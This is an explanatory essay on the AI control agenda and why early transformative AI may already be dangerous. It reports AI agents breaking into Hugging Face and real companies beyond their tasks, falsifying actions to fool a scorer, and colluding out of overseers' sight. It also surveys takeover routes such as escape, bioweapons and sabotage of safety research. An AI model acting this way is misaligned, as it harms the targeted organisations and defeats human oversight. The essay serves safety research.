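# Why danger from early transformative AI shapes the AI control agenda and the timing of safeguards

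## Early transformative AI, superintelligence and AI control

AI safety, the study of how to keep AI from doing serious harm, long focused mainly on superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans at virtually every intellectual task. Some researchers now think catastrophic danger would begin sooner, with systems about as capable as people. This view motivates AI control, a research agenda for safety measures that work even if a model is acting against its developers. It is also a reason for rules from AI companies and legislators that call for specific safeguards once a model reaches a set level of capability.

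### Transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, or that can greatly speed up research. The definition includes research because a system that did most of the work of designing its own successor would change the course of events, even if it had little effect on the wider economy for months. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, imagines that AI systems in the last few years before transformative AI will make money and do useful things but be "not dramatically world-changing".

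Early transformative AI means the first systems to get past that point. They are roughly human-level in ability and far short of superintelligence.

People who call AI "transformative" do not always mean the same transformation. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists more than a dozen candidates, including faster medical research, mass unemployment, military control in fewer hands, and new ways for people to find information and coordinate. It then sketches three orders in which such changes could come. In the first, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in a world much like the present one. In the second, AI agents spread through the economy first, and society learns by trial and error to handle systems about as capable as humans.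 In the third, AI changes how people form beliefs and make decisions before any very powerful agent exists.

Whether AI self-improvement or economic change comes first affects how much warning people get. If self-improvement comes first, the early stage may be short and may happen almost entirely inside one company, whereas if the economy changes first, the stage is long and public. Forethought thinks the sudden path gets more attention than it deserves, partly because it is the easiest to picture. A system can also be transformative without being able to act against its developers, so the argument about early danger is mostly about agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and especially about agents that do AI research.

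### Where the early stage begins

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth (2025), an AI safety researcher and critic of the control agenda, uses a deliberately oversimplified model with only two stages, early transformative AI and superintelligence. He loosely defines the early stage as "human-ish" ability, which is enough for his argument because it concerns superintelligence. This definition would not help a company decide whether a new model had reached the early stage.

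*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) defines human-level AI more precisely, as performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. This is still a measure of what a system can do when tested, and a system could pass while doing little to speed anything up.

Thomas Larsen and Ryan Greenblatt measure the effect directly. They wrote the alignment roadmap that accompanies the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. (The group is a nonprofit research foundation, and the scenario came out in July 2026, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.) On their definition a system is initially transformative if it meets either of two conditions:

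- it makes the labour that goes into AI research more than three times as fast;
- it can do virtually all of the job of a reasonably senior research engineer at an AI company, taking the job as a remote worker would have done it in early 2025.

The first condition is that AI labour speeds up the labour part of AI research threefold, compared with research done without it. If the people on a team need thirty weeks to design a set of experiments, write the code and interpret the results, a threefold speed-up cuts that to ten. But research also takes computing power, and an experiment that occupies a cluster of chips for a week may still take a week however quickly someone wrote the code. A company whose research labour goes three times as fast should therefore expect its models to improve less than three times as fast.

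Other writing on control reserves "transformatively useful" for AI that could substantially reduce the risk from later AI, probably by speeding up research and development by a large factor, perhaps thirty rather than three. The difference is large enough to change the argument. If the threshold is three, early transformative AI arrives soon, but the claim that it could cause a catastrophe is a bold one because the system is not very strong. The claim is much easier to believe if the threshold is thirty, though a system that strong may be considerably harder to contain. People who disagree about whether early transformative AI is dangerous may therefore be using different thresholds.

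The end of the early stage is even vaguer. The handoff, when humans let AI systems manage further AI development and its risks, is one marker somewhere near it. But the research speed-up at which AI becomes capable enough for a handoff is very uncertain, and Larsen's 80 percent interval for it runs from 5 to 100 times.

As of December 2026, the leading systems are approaching the early stage or already in it, depending on the definition. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risk, found that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. METR attributed the increase mostly to AI, with human researchers still in charge. The figure measures how fast the models improve, so it cannot be compared directly with the threefold criterion for labour.

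### Misalignment, scheming and the two kinds of remedy

Misalignment is an AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend. For example, a coding agent meant to repair a program might delete the failing tests, pursuing a passing score when its developers wanted working software. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, treats misalignment and ordinary malfunction as separate ways of losing control of an AI. It argues that malfunctions might still happen occasionally even if someone solved misalignment completely.

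A scheming AI is a misaligned AI that deliberately hides its aims and works to undermine its developers. The coding agent above isn't necessarily scheming, because it may do the same thing openly every time. It would be scheming if it behaved well whenever it thought it was being tested, in order to gain more freedom to pursue its own aims later. Control researchers worry most about scheming because a schemer would try to look well-behaved, so good test results would be weak evidence that it is safe.

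The two broad responses are alignment, which is work to give an AI the intended aims, and AI control, which consists of safety measures meant to prevent unacceptable outcomes even if the AI is misaligned and resists them. Episode 27 of the podcast AXRP (2024), an interview with Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, two of the main proponents of AI control, similarly describes alignment as work to ensure that AIs don't want to take over the world, and control as work to ensure that they couldn't even if they tried.

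Banks use both methods on their own staff. A bank checks references and criminal records in the hope of hiring honest cashiers, which corresponds to alignment. It also counts the till every evening, caps what any one employee can transfer and requires a second signature above the cap, which corresponds to control. The cap makes sense even if the manager doesn't believe that the cashiers are thieves, because the manager can't be sure about every one of them and a mistake would be expensive.

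The comparison also suggests where control might stop working. Counting the till works because the person counting can follow what the cashier did. A superintelligent cashier could presumably take the money in ways that no auditor would recognise as theft. Control's proponents accept some version of this. In the summary Wentworth quotes, they claim that control can work for early transformatively useful AIs, and that this requires no fundamental research breakthroughs.

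### The central view

On this view, the first AI systems useful enough to change the course of events could also cause a catastrophe before superintelligence exists.

"Could" refers to what a system is able to do if nobody takes countermeasures. It does not mean that catastrophe is likely or that the system would aim to cause one. "Before" refers to the order of ability levels. The time between early transformative AI and superintelligence might be ten years or a few months, which would matter a great deal in practice but would not affect whether the statement is true.

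"Catastrophe" is harder to define because researchers have not agreed on how bad a loss of control must be, or how capable the AI behind it must be. Stix and colleagues reviewed existing definitions and found that some researchers tie loss of control explicitly to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Their own scale has three degrees. A deviation does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. A bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Writers on control usually mean something near the strict end. A bounded loss of control would still make a weaker form of the central view true, and it is easier to believe that a human-level system could cause a bounded loss than a strict one.

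The central view can be true even if early systems carry less than half of the total risk from AI. Suppose, for illustration, that early systems bring a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and that superintelligence brings a 60 percent chance if humanity gets that far. The total risk is then 64 percent (10 percent, plus 60 percent of the remaining 90). The central view is true in this example, even though early systems account for less than a sixth of the total.

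Wentworth notes that many researchers put the chance of AI doom between 2 and 20 percent, apparently because they think that is how likely an early system is to scheme and succeed. He considers the range sensible for that one event but thinks most of the danger comes later, from stronger AI. He therefore disagrees with control researchers about what share of the risk their work addresses and how much effort it deserves. Even if he is right on both points, early transformative AI would still pose the danger that control is meant to reduce.

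Larsen and Greenblatt, who hold the central view, reject the claim that today's systems are already catastrophic, though the view is commonly mistaken for that claim. Their roadmap treats the whole period before the threefold mark as preparation, when AIs are too weak to pose major existential risks directly or to transform safety work. Around the mark, Larsen and Greenblatt expect scheming to become a serious concern and AI to become very useful for reducing risk. Much of the case for control depends on the empirical bet that these two changes will happen at about the same time.

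Evidence about current models therefore bears on the view only indirectly. The view could be true even if models below the usefulness threshold are harmless, and the hacking incidents that AI agents caused in 2026 don't establish it. There would be strong evidence against it if a system had clearly passed that threshold but still could not cause a catastrophe with every safeguard turned off.

### What researchers infer from it

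Two recommendations follow from the central view, or at least its supporters say they do.

If early transformative AI may be dangerous, and developers may be unable to tell whether it shares their aims, it makes sense to invest in control measures that work either way. A more ambitious version of the argument adds that developers could use the labour of controlled AI systems to solve the harder safety problems of later ones. This requires a range of ability in which AI can greatly help with safety but cannot disempower humanity, given the safeguards in place. Early danger alone does not show that such a range exists. A system might become uncontrollable before it becomes useful, in which case control would not help when it was needed.

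The other recommendation concerns the timing of safeguards, which are any measures that lower the chance or the harm of dangerous AI behaviour or misuse, including security, monitoring, limits on access and pauses in development. If danger begins with early transformative AI, safeguards finished in time for superintelligence come too late. Even safeguards finished by the release of an early system may come too late, since danger could begin with internal use, when a developer uses a model inside the company, often before release. The Indian Express reported that the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were unreleased.

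Nobody can predict exactly when a given ability will appear, so companies and legislators tie safeguards to the ability itself. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a stated safeguard becomes due. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. A cautious developer would set such a threshold below the level where the danger begins. The gap between the two is the safety margin. Choosing it requires an estimate of where the danger begins, which the central view in its general form does not supply.

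Someone can consistently accept either recommendation without the other. A person who thinks control will fail against any AI worth worrying about can still want strong security and a readiness to pause in place early. Another person can work on control while doubting that anyone can measure a capability threshold well enough to base a law on it.

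## Why AI short of superintelligence could cause a catastrophe

A company could lose control of its first transformative AI systems, with terrible results, before anyone has built a superintelligence, if three premises hold. The first is that AI companies will run very large numbers of roughly human-level systems at high speed and give them wide access to the company's own code and computers. The second is that nobody can yet verify what goals these systems have. The third is that some ways of causing a catastrophe require only numbers, speed and access, with no insight beyond what clever people already have.

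The argument fails if any one of its parts is false. If the systems were few or had little access, their aims would hardly matter, and if people could confirm those aims, large numbers and wide access would be mostly good. The events of 2026 have made some of the parts harder to dispute.

### Numbers, speed and access

A single AI of ordinary human ability would presumably fail to overthrow civilisation, just as a single person would. But a developer that can run one copy of a model can usually run thousands. Greenblatt imagines a company that has just automated its research and now has the equivalent of 20,000 top researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person. At that speed, each does about 100 days of work over a weekend, while most of their human supervisors are at home.

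These AI systems would also do unusually sensitive work. In early 2025, Greenblatt roughly guessed that OpenAI used only a quarter of its computing power to serve customers and the rest for experiments and training. He expects the customers' share to shrink once AI can do the research. Early transformative systems would then spend much of their time writing the code that trains and tests later systems. Greenblatt worries that staff could eventually lose track even of which programs had run.

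It's unclear, however, whether many copies of one model would be a formidable opponent. Twenty thousand copies share the same blind spots, and an idea that is beyond one of them may be beyond them all. Chips may also limit research more than labour does. Greenblatt allows for this possibility. His median guess was that AI progress would speed up twentyfold, but at the 25th percentile of his forecast, progress is barely faster than before. A shortage of chips for experiments would slow research more than it would slow an attack on a computer network, which needs few such experiments.

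An incident in July 2026 gives better evidence on whether copies of an AI can do more together than one can alone. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and intended each to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and a large store of messages. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

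The agents divided up the work. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to one coordinator. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances on the exercise, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. By 12 July the agents had gotten far enough into Hugging Face's systems to read private database records.

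The agents were also foolish. One announced a risky step and gave the others about forty seconds to object before going ahead. The agents had worked out the answers to their exercises early on, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any answer they had found by the wrong method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about this scorer. OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts, so they could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

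A large group of agents can evidently carry out a serious intrusion without being especially wise. It is less clear whether they could have beaten a determined defence. Many agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The investigators did not assess how much harm the break-in did. One investigator, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

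### Aims that nobody can verify

Karnofsky, in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, gives several reasons why testing may fail to establish what an AI is aiming at, none of which requires the AI to be smarter than its testers. An AI might only look well-behaved, as Lance Armstrong looked clean while hiding his drug use. Good behaviour while people are in charge is poor evidence of how an AI would behave with power over them, as King Lear found with his daughters. Tests on weaker models can miss behaviour that only stronger ones are capable of, much as experiments on mice can mislead doctors about people.

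Anthropic ran into a version of the problem in 2026, even though it could read its models' written reasoning. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September, covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

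In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used what it had gained to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, because it assumed that a company sharing the fictional target's name must be part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns. The fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

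In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation and the company accepted that they believed it. By September, it had changed its mind. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

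Anthropic at first misjudged why the models had acted as they did, even though it had built them and could examine their reasoning and some of their internal activity. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. Nothing in its pre-release tests had indicated misalignment this serious, and it has still not found a single root cause in the models' training.

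This is good evidence that aims are hard to verify, but it isn't evidence of scheming. Anthropic found no coordination between copies, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The OpenAI agents also had narrow motives. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack during its busiest hour classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some wrote that it was unethical, but very few held back.

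The OpenAI agents' attitude to people is harder to interpret. The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. In at least 96 transcripts, agents falsified actions. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests, which the agents said were meant to fool a scorer they imagined. The investigators saw only rare, weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people, but could not rule out that they had missed something worse.

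Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks failures of this kind are much less alarming than scheming. He calls them "bounded misalignment" in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). Such a model may cut corners or break rules to finish its task, but it doesn't pretend to do the task while pursuing an unrelated goal. If current models are like this, a developer can use one model to watch another without worrying that the two will conspire, and each additional monitor improves the chance of catching a failure. Barak points out that models can already carry out long plans. One OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and the summary of its reasoning alone filled 125 pages.

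The Hugging Face break-in partly fits this account. The agents' goals stayed close to their tasks, as Barak would expect. But agents with different tasks cooperated on a large scale and made sacrifices for what they called the collective, though their instructions for the exercise did not ask them to cooperate. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which may explain part of this. Such cooperation is a problem for a scheme in which models monitor each other.

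The investigators had to rely on such a scheme themselves. They had far more material than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

Barak accepts that scheming could still emerge as models improve. He also thinks that bounded misalignment could do extreme harm once AI carries out AI research, because the fault could grow or shrink as each generation passes it to the next. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink. The evidence so far cannot settle the matter. The terms of the Hugging Face investigation excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which may be the most important question for the argument about early danger.

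### Early and late routes to takeover

Greenblatt distinguishes ways an AI could take over early on from ways that would become possible only later, once AI had abilities far beyond any human's. Such an AI might invent a technology that gave it overwhelming military power, or persuade people to act wildly against their own interests, though Greenblatt isn't sure that anything could be that persuasive.

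The early routes to catastrophe depend more on an AI's position than on its intelligence. An AI might use large amounts of its developer's computing power without supervision, or arrange for the next model to serve its aims instead of the company's. It might also escape, build its own industrial base, and then kill most people with biological weapons. Greenblatt thinks even this last plan could in principle work for AIs no cleverer than people, if they are fast and extremely well coordinated.

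If human-level ability is enough to cause a catastrophe, why has no group of humans caused one? Greenblatt answers that hardly anyone wants to, and that a large conspiracy must recruit people who may betray it. Copies of one AI might not have the problem of betrayal. The Hugging Face attack offers some support for this, since more than 90 percent of the agents active on the shared message board during the attack took part. At least one agent refused because the activity was malicious, but it did not report the others.

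A serious weakness of the escape plan is that an AI that had killed most of humanity would need robots or captive workers to keep power stations and factories running. Greenblatt admits that it isn't obvious how this would go. A patient AI might prefer to wait until robots were plentiful and its position was stronger. But waiting is risky, because its developer could replace it with a newer model that had different aims, or safety researchers could catch it. An AI with long-term aims might therefore act early even if its chances were poor.

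### Direct and indirect harm

AI short of superintelligence could cause two kinds of catastrophic harm, which require different levels of ability. It could do direct harm by escaping, carrying out large cyberattacks, or helping someone build a weapon. It could also do harm indirectly, through later AI, by sabotaging safety research or training its successors to have the wrong aims.

AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, at least, has grown very quickly. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra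 and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, without human help. The designers had not deliberately left a way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168 and the time at about 15 hours.

Zero Energy was easier than a real target in several respects. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no security team or defensive AI responded to the intrusion. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break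 into any hardened organisation, but added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

The result is evidence of the models' ability but not of their intent, since AISI had instructed them to break in. A model that fails such a test can still do harm. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, yet it made up about 5 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

Breaking into one company is still far from causing a catastrophe. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end, because cheap AI labour can fix bugs, install updates and watch networks that nobody has time to watch now. But attackers may adopt it sooner, which would create a dangerous period before defenders catch up. With weapons, would-be attackers usually lack materials and manufacturing as well as knowledge. Barak thinks biological weapons may depend most on knowledge, since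 many people may be able to get the materials and equipment.

The danger from weapons doesn't require the AI to be misaligned. An obedient AI could help a murderous user, so a developer that had somehow verified its model's aims would still need safeguards against misuse.

Indirect harm requires less ability than most direct harm. An agent that attacks a power grid has to defeat people whose job is to keep it out, but an agent doing safety research already has the access it needs and doesn't have to do anything difficult with it. Suppose a company asks its AI to check whether the next model hides its aims. The AI could sabotage the project by doing slightly bad work, which would be hard to recognize as sabotage because honest researchers often do slightly bad work too. Nobody could check its conclusion against the right answer, because the project was meant to find that answer. If the company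 then trained and released a model with the wrong aims, that more capable model could do the damage.

In Karnofsky's scenario, this kind of harm develops gradually, through a series of reasonable decisions. A company's customer service AIs give false information and insult people, so the company trains them to stop, and the problems become rare. Some observers conclude that the market will take care of safety. Later AIs are about as useful to a research team as a top human scientist. Most of their work goes into making AI more powerful, though, and safety research remains a niche.

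In Karnofsky's scenario, the incidents then become more serious. Some AIs fake data to make their new algorithms look better than the old ones, and people use the algorithms for a while before discovering that they improve nothing. Other AIs steal money or manipulate the people who train them. The company again trains the behaviour away and incidents become rare, but this time the AIs are learning to avoid detection and plan further ahead. One employee cites a chart of falling incidents as proof of safety, and a colleague replies that the chart would look the same if the AIs were getting better at hiding. The scenario can end with misaligned AI running the world.

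Karnofsky means this as an illustration and expects most of the details to be wrong. But developers already face the problem with the chart. After its incidents, Anthropic added tests for the behaviours involved and expanded its alignment training. In a re-creation of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The improvement may be real, but Anthropic is cautious about how far it extends to the real world. Newer models also don't always look better. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

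To give a successor its own aims, an early AI would have to know how to instil aims reliably, which human researchers have not worked out how to do. If it only sabotaged the safety work, its successor might share neither its aims nor ours. A far-sighted schemer might hold back for that reason, but a reckless AI might not think that far ahead, and it could help cause a catastrophe even if it gained nothing from it.

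None of the 2026 evidence shows a model sabotaging safety research to influence its successors. The Hugging Face agents did something related on a small scale when they tried to cheat on an exercise that measured their own hacking ability. If they had fooled the scoring, OpenAI would have misjudged what its models could do, even though no agent was trying to mislead the company about future risks.

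When an early system does harm through its successor, the direct cause of the catastrophe may be a superintelligence. Someone who thinks that most of the risk comes from superintelligence can therefore accept this part of the argument and still classify the catastrophe as one caused by superintelligence. But people would have had their chance to prevent it earlier, while the weaker system was still doing the research.

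### How well the sceptics' premises have held up

The case for putting off the subject looked stronger in mid-2025. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the American policy institute Brookings, accepted that general AI would be extremely risky if developers had not solved misalignment, but argued that such AI was remote. Gains from larger training runs had slowed, and the newer reasoning methods helped mainly in fields with clear right answers, such as mathematics and coding. In a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician.

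This last premise no longer holds. METR's finding that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents cannot do a technician's work. Nor is the slowdown visible in hacking ability, since AI went from breaking into a weakly defended network to breaking into a hardened one in about eight months. The point about clear right answers holds up better, because a hacking exercise also has an obvious test of success. The surveyed researchers may also turn out to be right, but the argument for early danger would still apply to an AI that could speed up research and break into networks without being generally intelligent in every sense.

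Brookings also described AI models as tools that do what people tell them to. OpenAI's instructions restricted the agents to one specified way of solving each exercise, but hundreds of them attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, instead. A defender of the tool view can correctly reply that the agents were still trying to pass the exercise, and that Brookings itself warned about badly specified tasks. That doesn't make the attack less serious for Hugging Face, nor does it support the conclusion that there is plenty of time to solve the problem, which depended on general AI being far away. Whether society will absorb AI slowly is a separate question.

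The quality of the research gives a better reason for doubt. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to an AI seeking power and resisting correction. It examined whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, covered the property's full scope, and had findings likely to hold in the real world. It concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence rather than an estimate of how likely loss of control is.

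The results varied between properties. Strategic deception was the most studied, but the models may have been imitating a familiar pattern in artificial situations. Two studies had opposite results on autonomous replication, an AI's ability to copy itself to other computers, which escape plans usually depend on. The evidence was slightly against situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. No study did well on whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. The evidence received only a weak grade, even though Uuk and colleagues suspect that their sample favoured striking results, because studies that find nothing attract less attention.

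The models in those studies date from mid-2025 at the latest. The break-ins of 2026 supply some of the missing evidence, because they happened on real systems. But they mostly strengthen the evidence for one of the eight properties, reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways the developers did not intend. They provide much less evidence about long-term deception or an AI seeking power for its own ends, and the early routes to takeover depend heavily on those.

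Better evidence on these points may never be available. Uuk and colleagues note that a realistic test for the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly, because finding out whether a model would take over would mean giving it a real opportunity to do so. They recommend sustained investment in evaluation and think regulators should not demand the same standard of evidence for loss of control as for risks with simpler causes.

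## How early danger leads to AI control, and where control stops

The evidence that early transformative AI could cause a catastrophe is incomplete, and the largest gap concerns scheming. Supporters of AI control think companies should act before anyone has closed that gap. Their argument has four premises:

1. The first AI systems useful enough to change the course of events may also be dangerous.
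2. When those systems arrive, their developers will not be able to rule out scheming.
3. Outside safeguards can still contain systems at that level, because the gap between the AI and its overseers is small.
4. Work that the systems do safely during that period can reduce the risk from later, stronger AI.

If all four claims are true, companies should prepare control measures now, run the first very useful systems under them, and use much of those systems' labour to make later AI safe. The summary Wentworth quotes from Greenblatt and Shlegeris is mainly about the safeguards. If they are right that control needs no fundamental research breakthrough at this stage, it mostly takes engineering and effort.

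The argument can also fail in part. If the safeguards hold but the AI's safety work turns out to be worthless, control would have prevented an early catastrophe but left the company no better prepared for the next, stronger system. The extra months would still be useful, because people might use them to agree on a pause, but that is much less than control's supporters hope for.

### Testing the premises

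The break-ins of 2026 make it fairly easy to accept that very useful systems may be dangerous. Usefulness and danger also depend on many of the same abilities. An agent needs persistence, coding skill and the ability to manage a lot of computing power both to run a company's experiments for days without help and to do serious harm from inside the company. The premise is only that these systems may be dangerous, but that is enough to justify a precaution whose burden is small compared with the possible harm.

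The premise about scheming is also modest, since it doesn't require any AI to scheme. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, described the usual plan in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in October 2025. Under this plan, developers start out unsure whether their AI systems want power and can't confidently trust them. The premise would be false if developers could reliably detect scheming, or had good reason to think it never arises in systems of this kind. Neither seems likely to happen in time, given that Anthropic at first misjudged why its own models had broken into real organisations.

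More of the disagreement is about whether safeguards can hold. Control generally works by limiting what a model can access and having people and weaker, more trusted models check what it does. The checkers can be less capable than the AI, but they must be able to follow what it did, so it matters that the gap in capability is small.

The Hugging Face break-in is mixed evidence on this point. OpenAI failed to keep its agents apart, but the attack was over within days. The agents showed few signs of hiding from people, so the incident was a weak test of safeguards against a patient schemer.

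Checking also takes time, so control may keep an AI safe and still waste most of what it could do. Cotra points out that checking everything slows the work down, but if people stop checking, they may give the AIs the power to take over. Suppose a safety project would take a human team 100 weeks. If an AI does it in one week and people then spend ten weeks checking the result, the project goes about nine times as fast. A better AI that did the same work in a day would hardly help, because the ten weeks of checking would remain.

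Cotra is fairly optimistic that early AI can reduce later risk. She would use early transformative systems to control and align the next generation, which would then do the same for the generation after it. People often use a technology against the problems it creates. Cars made drive-by shootings possible, for example, but police use cars too. Cotra says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of this idea in their public safety plans.

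Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, suggests that besides doing alignment research, AI could make the world's software much harder to break into, forecast how dangerous a new model will be, and help rival countries negotiate and verify a slowdown. Some of these other uses might work even if alignment research proves hard to automate. Cotra thinks that people should start stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment early, because such physical projects take a long time and early AI might not help much with them.

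The conclusion also depends on a company being willing to spend the labour on safety, which the four premises leave out. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, noted that none of the companies had committed to spending a particular fraction of their AI labour this way. A company that moves half of its AI labour to safety could fall behind a competitor that moves none. Better control measures do not remove the incentive to use that labour elsewhere, and might even strengthen it by making it safer to use a powerful model for ordinary product work.

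### The useful and controllable range

Greenblatt and Shlegeris do not expect control alone to work for AI far beyond human ability. According to Carlsmith, restricting superhuman strategies would require superhuman monitoring. A company could restrict the system further, but past some point the system could no longer do much useful work.

Another reason Greenblatt focuses on early systems is that he thinks future researchers will have capable AI to help them with the problem of much stronger AI, so today's researchers would find it hard to compete. In his view, today's researchers should mostly make sure that their successors can use the first transformative systems safely and productively. He would still put some research into the possibility that control fails even for the weakest AI that is very useful.

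The control agenda therefore depends on a limited range of ability. Carlsmith, who calls it a "sweet spot", defines it by two conditions:

- AI systems are capable enough to radically improve people's ability to deal with dangerous AI, if developers can get them to do the work;
- the systems have no option of disempowering humanity, given what people have done to restrict them.

Carlsmith defines an option as a plan with more than a trivial chance of success. Whether an AI has one depends on both the AI and its safeguards. The same model might be inside the range at a company that watches it closely, and outside it at one that lets it run unsupervised on the main computing cluster. Better safeguards extend the range upwards, and AI can help build them. The lower end may differ between tasks, since an AI might be able to help governments negotiate before it can do alignment research.

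Systems inside the range are more frightening than earlier ones because safeguards may be the only thing preventing them from taking over, and because these systems are probably capable enough to help build stronger ones quickly. Carlsmith also distrusts any strategy of racing ahead until catastrophe is close and promising to stop just in time.

Beyond the range, AI systems could disempower humanity, and people rely on them to choose not to. Carlsmith calls this the "spicy zone". He expects superintelligent agents to be in it because he doubts that restricting their options would be enough, though he isn't certain. AI could still help with safety there, but only if people had already made enough progress on its motives.

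Danger varies within this zone. A modest reluctance to harm people might be enough to prevent a takeover that required thousands of copies of an AI to cooperate on one difficult plan. But if a single copy could take over in dozens of easy ways, its scruples would have to rule out all of them. It would also need less ambition to try, because it would be more likely to succeed.

### Phases, levels and the handoff

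Larsen and Greenblatt's four-phase roadmap applies a similar idea to a single company. The main *AI 2040* scenario from the AI Futures Project relies on decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, without which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Much of the roadmap covers a harder situation, in which a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead of its competitors and has no agreement between the two governments to rely on.

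| Phase | When it begins | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Already under way | The company prepares while AI is too weak to transform safety work |
| Mitigation and elicitation | AI makes research labour three times as fast | The company guards against scheming and tries to get good safety work from its AIs |
| Pause | AI is capable enough for a handoff | The company stops scaling up and spends most of its lead on safety |
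| After the handoff | Humans let AIs manage further development | The AIs build their successors and deal with competitors |

Larsen and Greenblatt think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of this plan, because a few months is too little time to achieve a high degree of safety. They also expect real companies to do something much less reasonable.

Two levels of ability determine much of the plan. The first is the minimum ability sufficient for a handoff. AI at this level could automate at least AI research and ongoing technical safety work, once developers had aligned it and trained it to use its abilities well. The second is the maximum ability that people can control. Above that level, safeguards either cannot reliably contain the AI or are too burdensome for the useful work it does.

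In the most convenient order, from weaker systems to stronger ones, the levels are:

threefold research labour → least ability for a handoff → greatest controllable ability → superintelligence

A company can then keep its AI under control up to the handoff level, stop scaling there, and use the AI's labour to find out whether a handoff would be safe. If AI far above the handoff level can still be controlled, the company could keep scaling under control. Larsen and Greenblatt doubt that this would help much, since people would still have to understand the research before relying on it. Scaling further makes more sense if weaker AI is too limited for the research, or if the company wants to avoid a handoff altogether.

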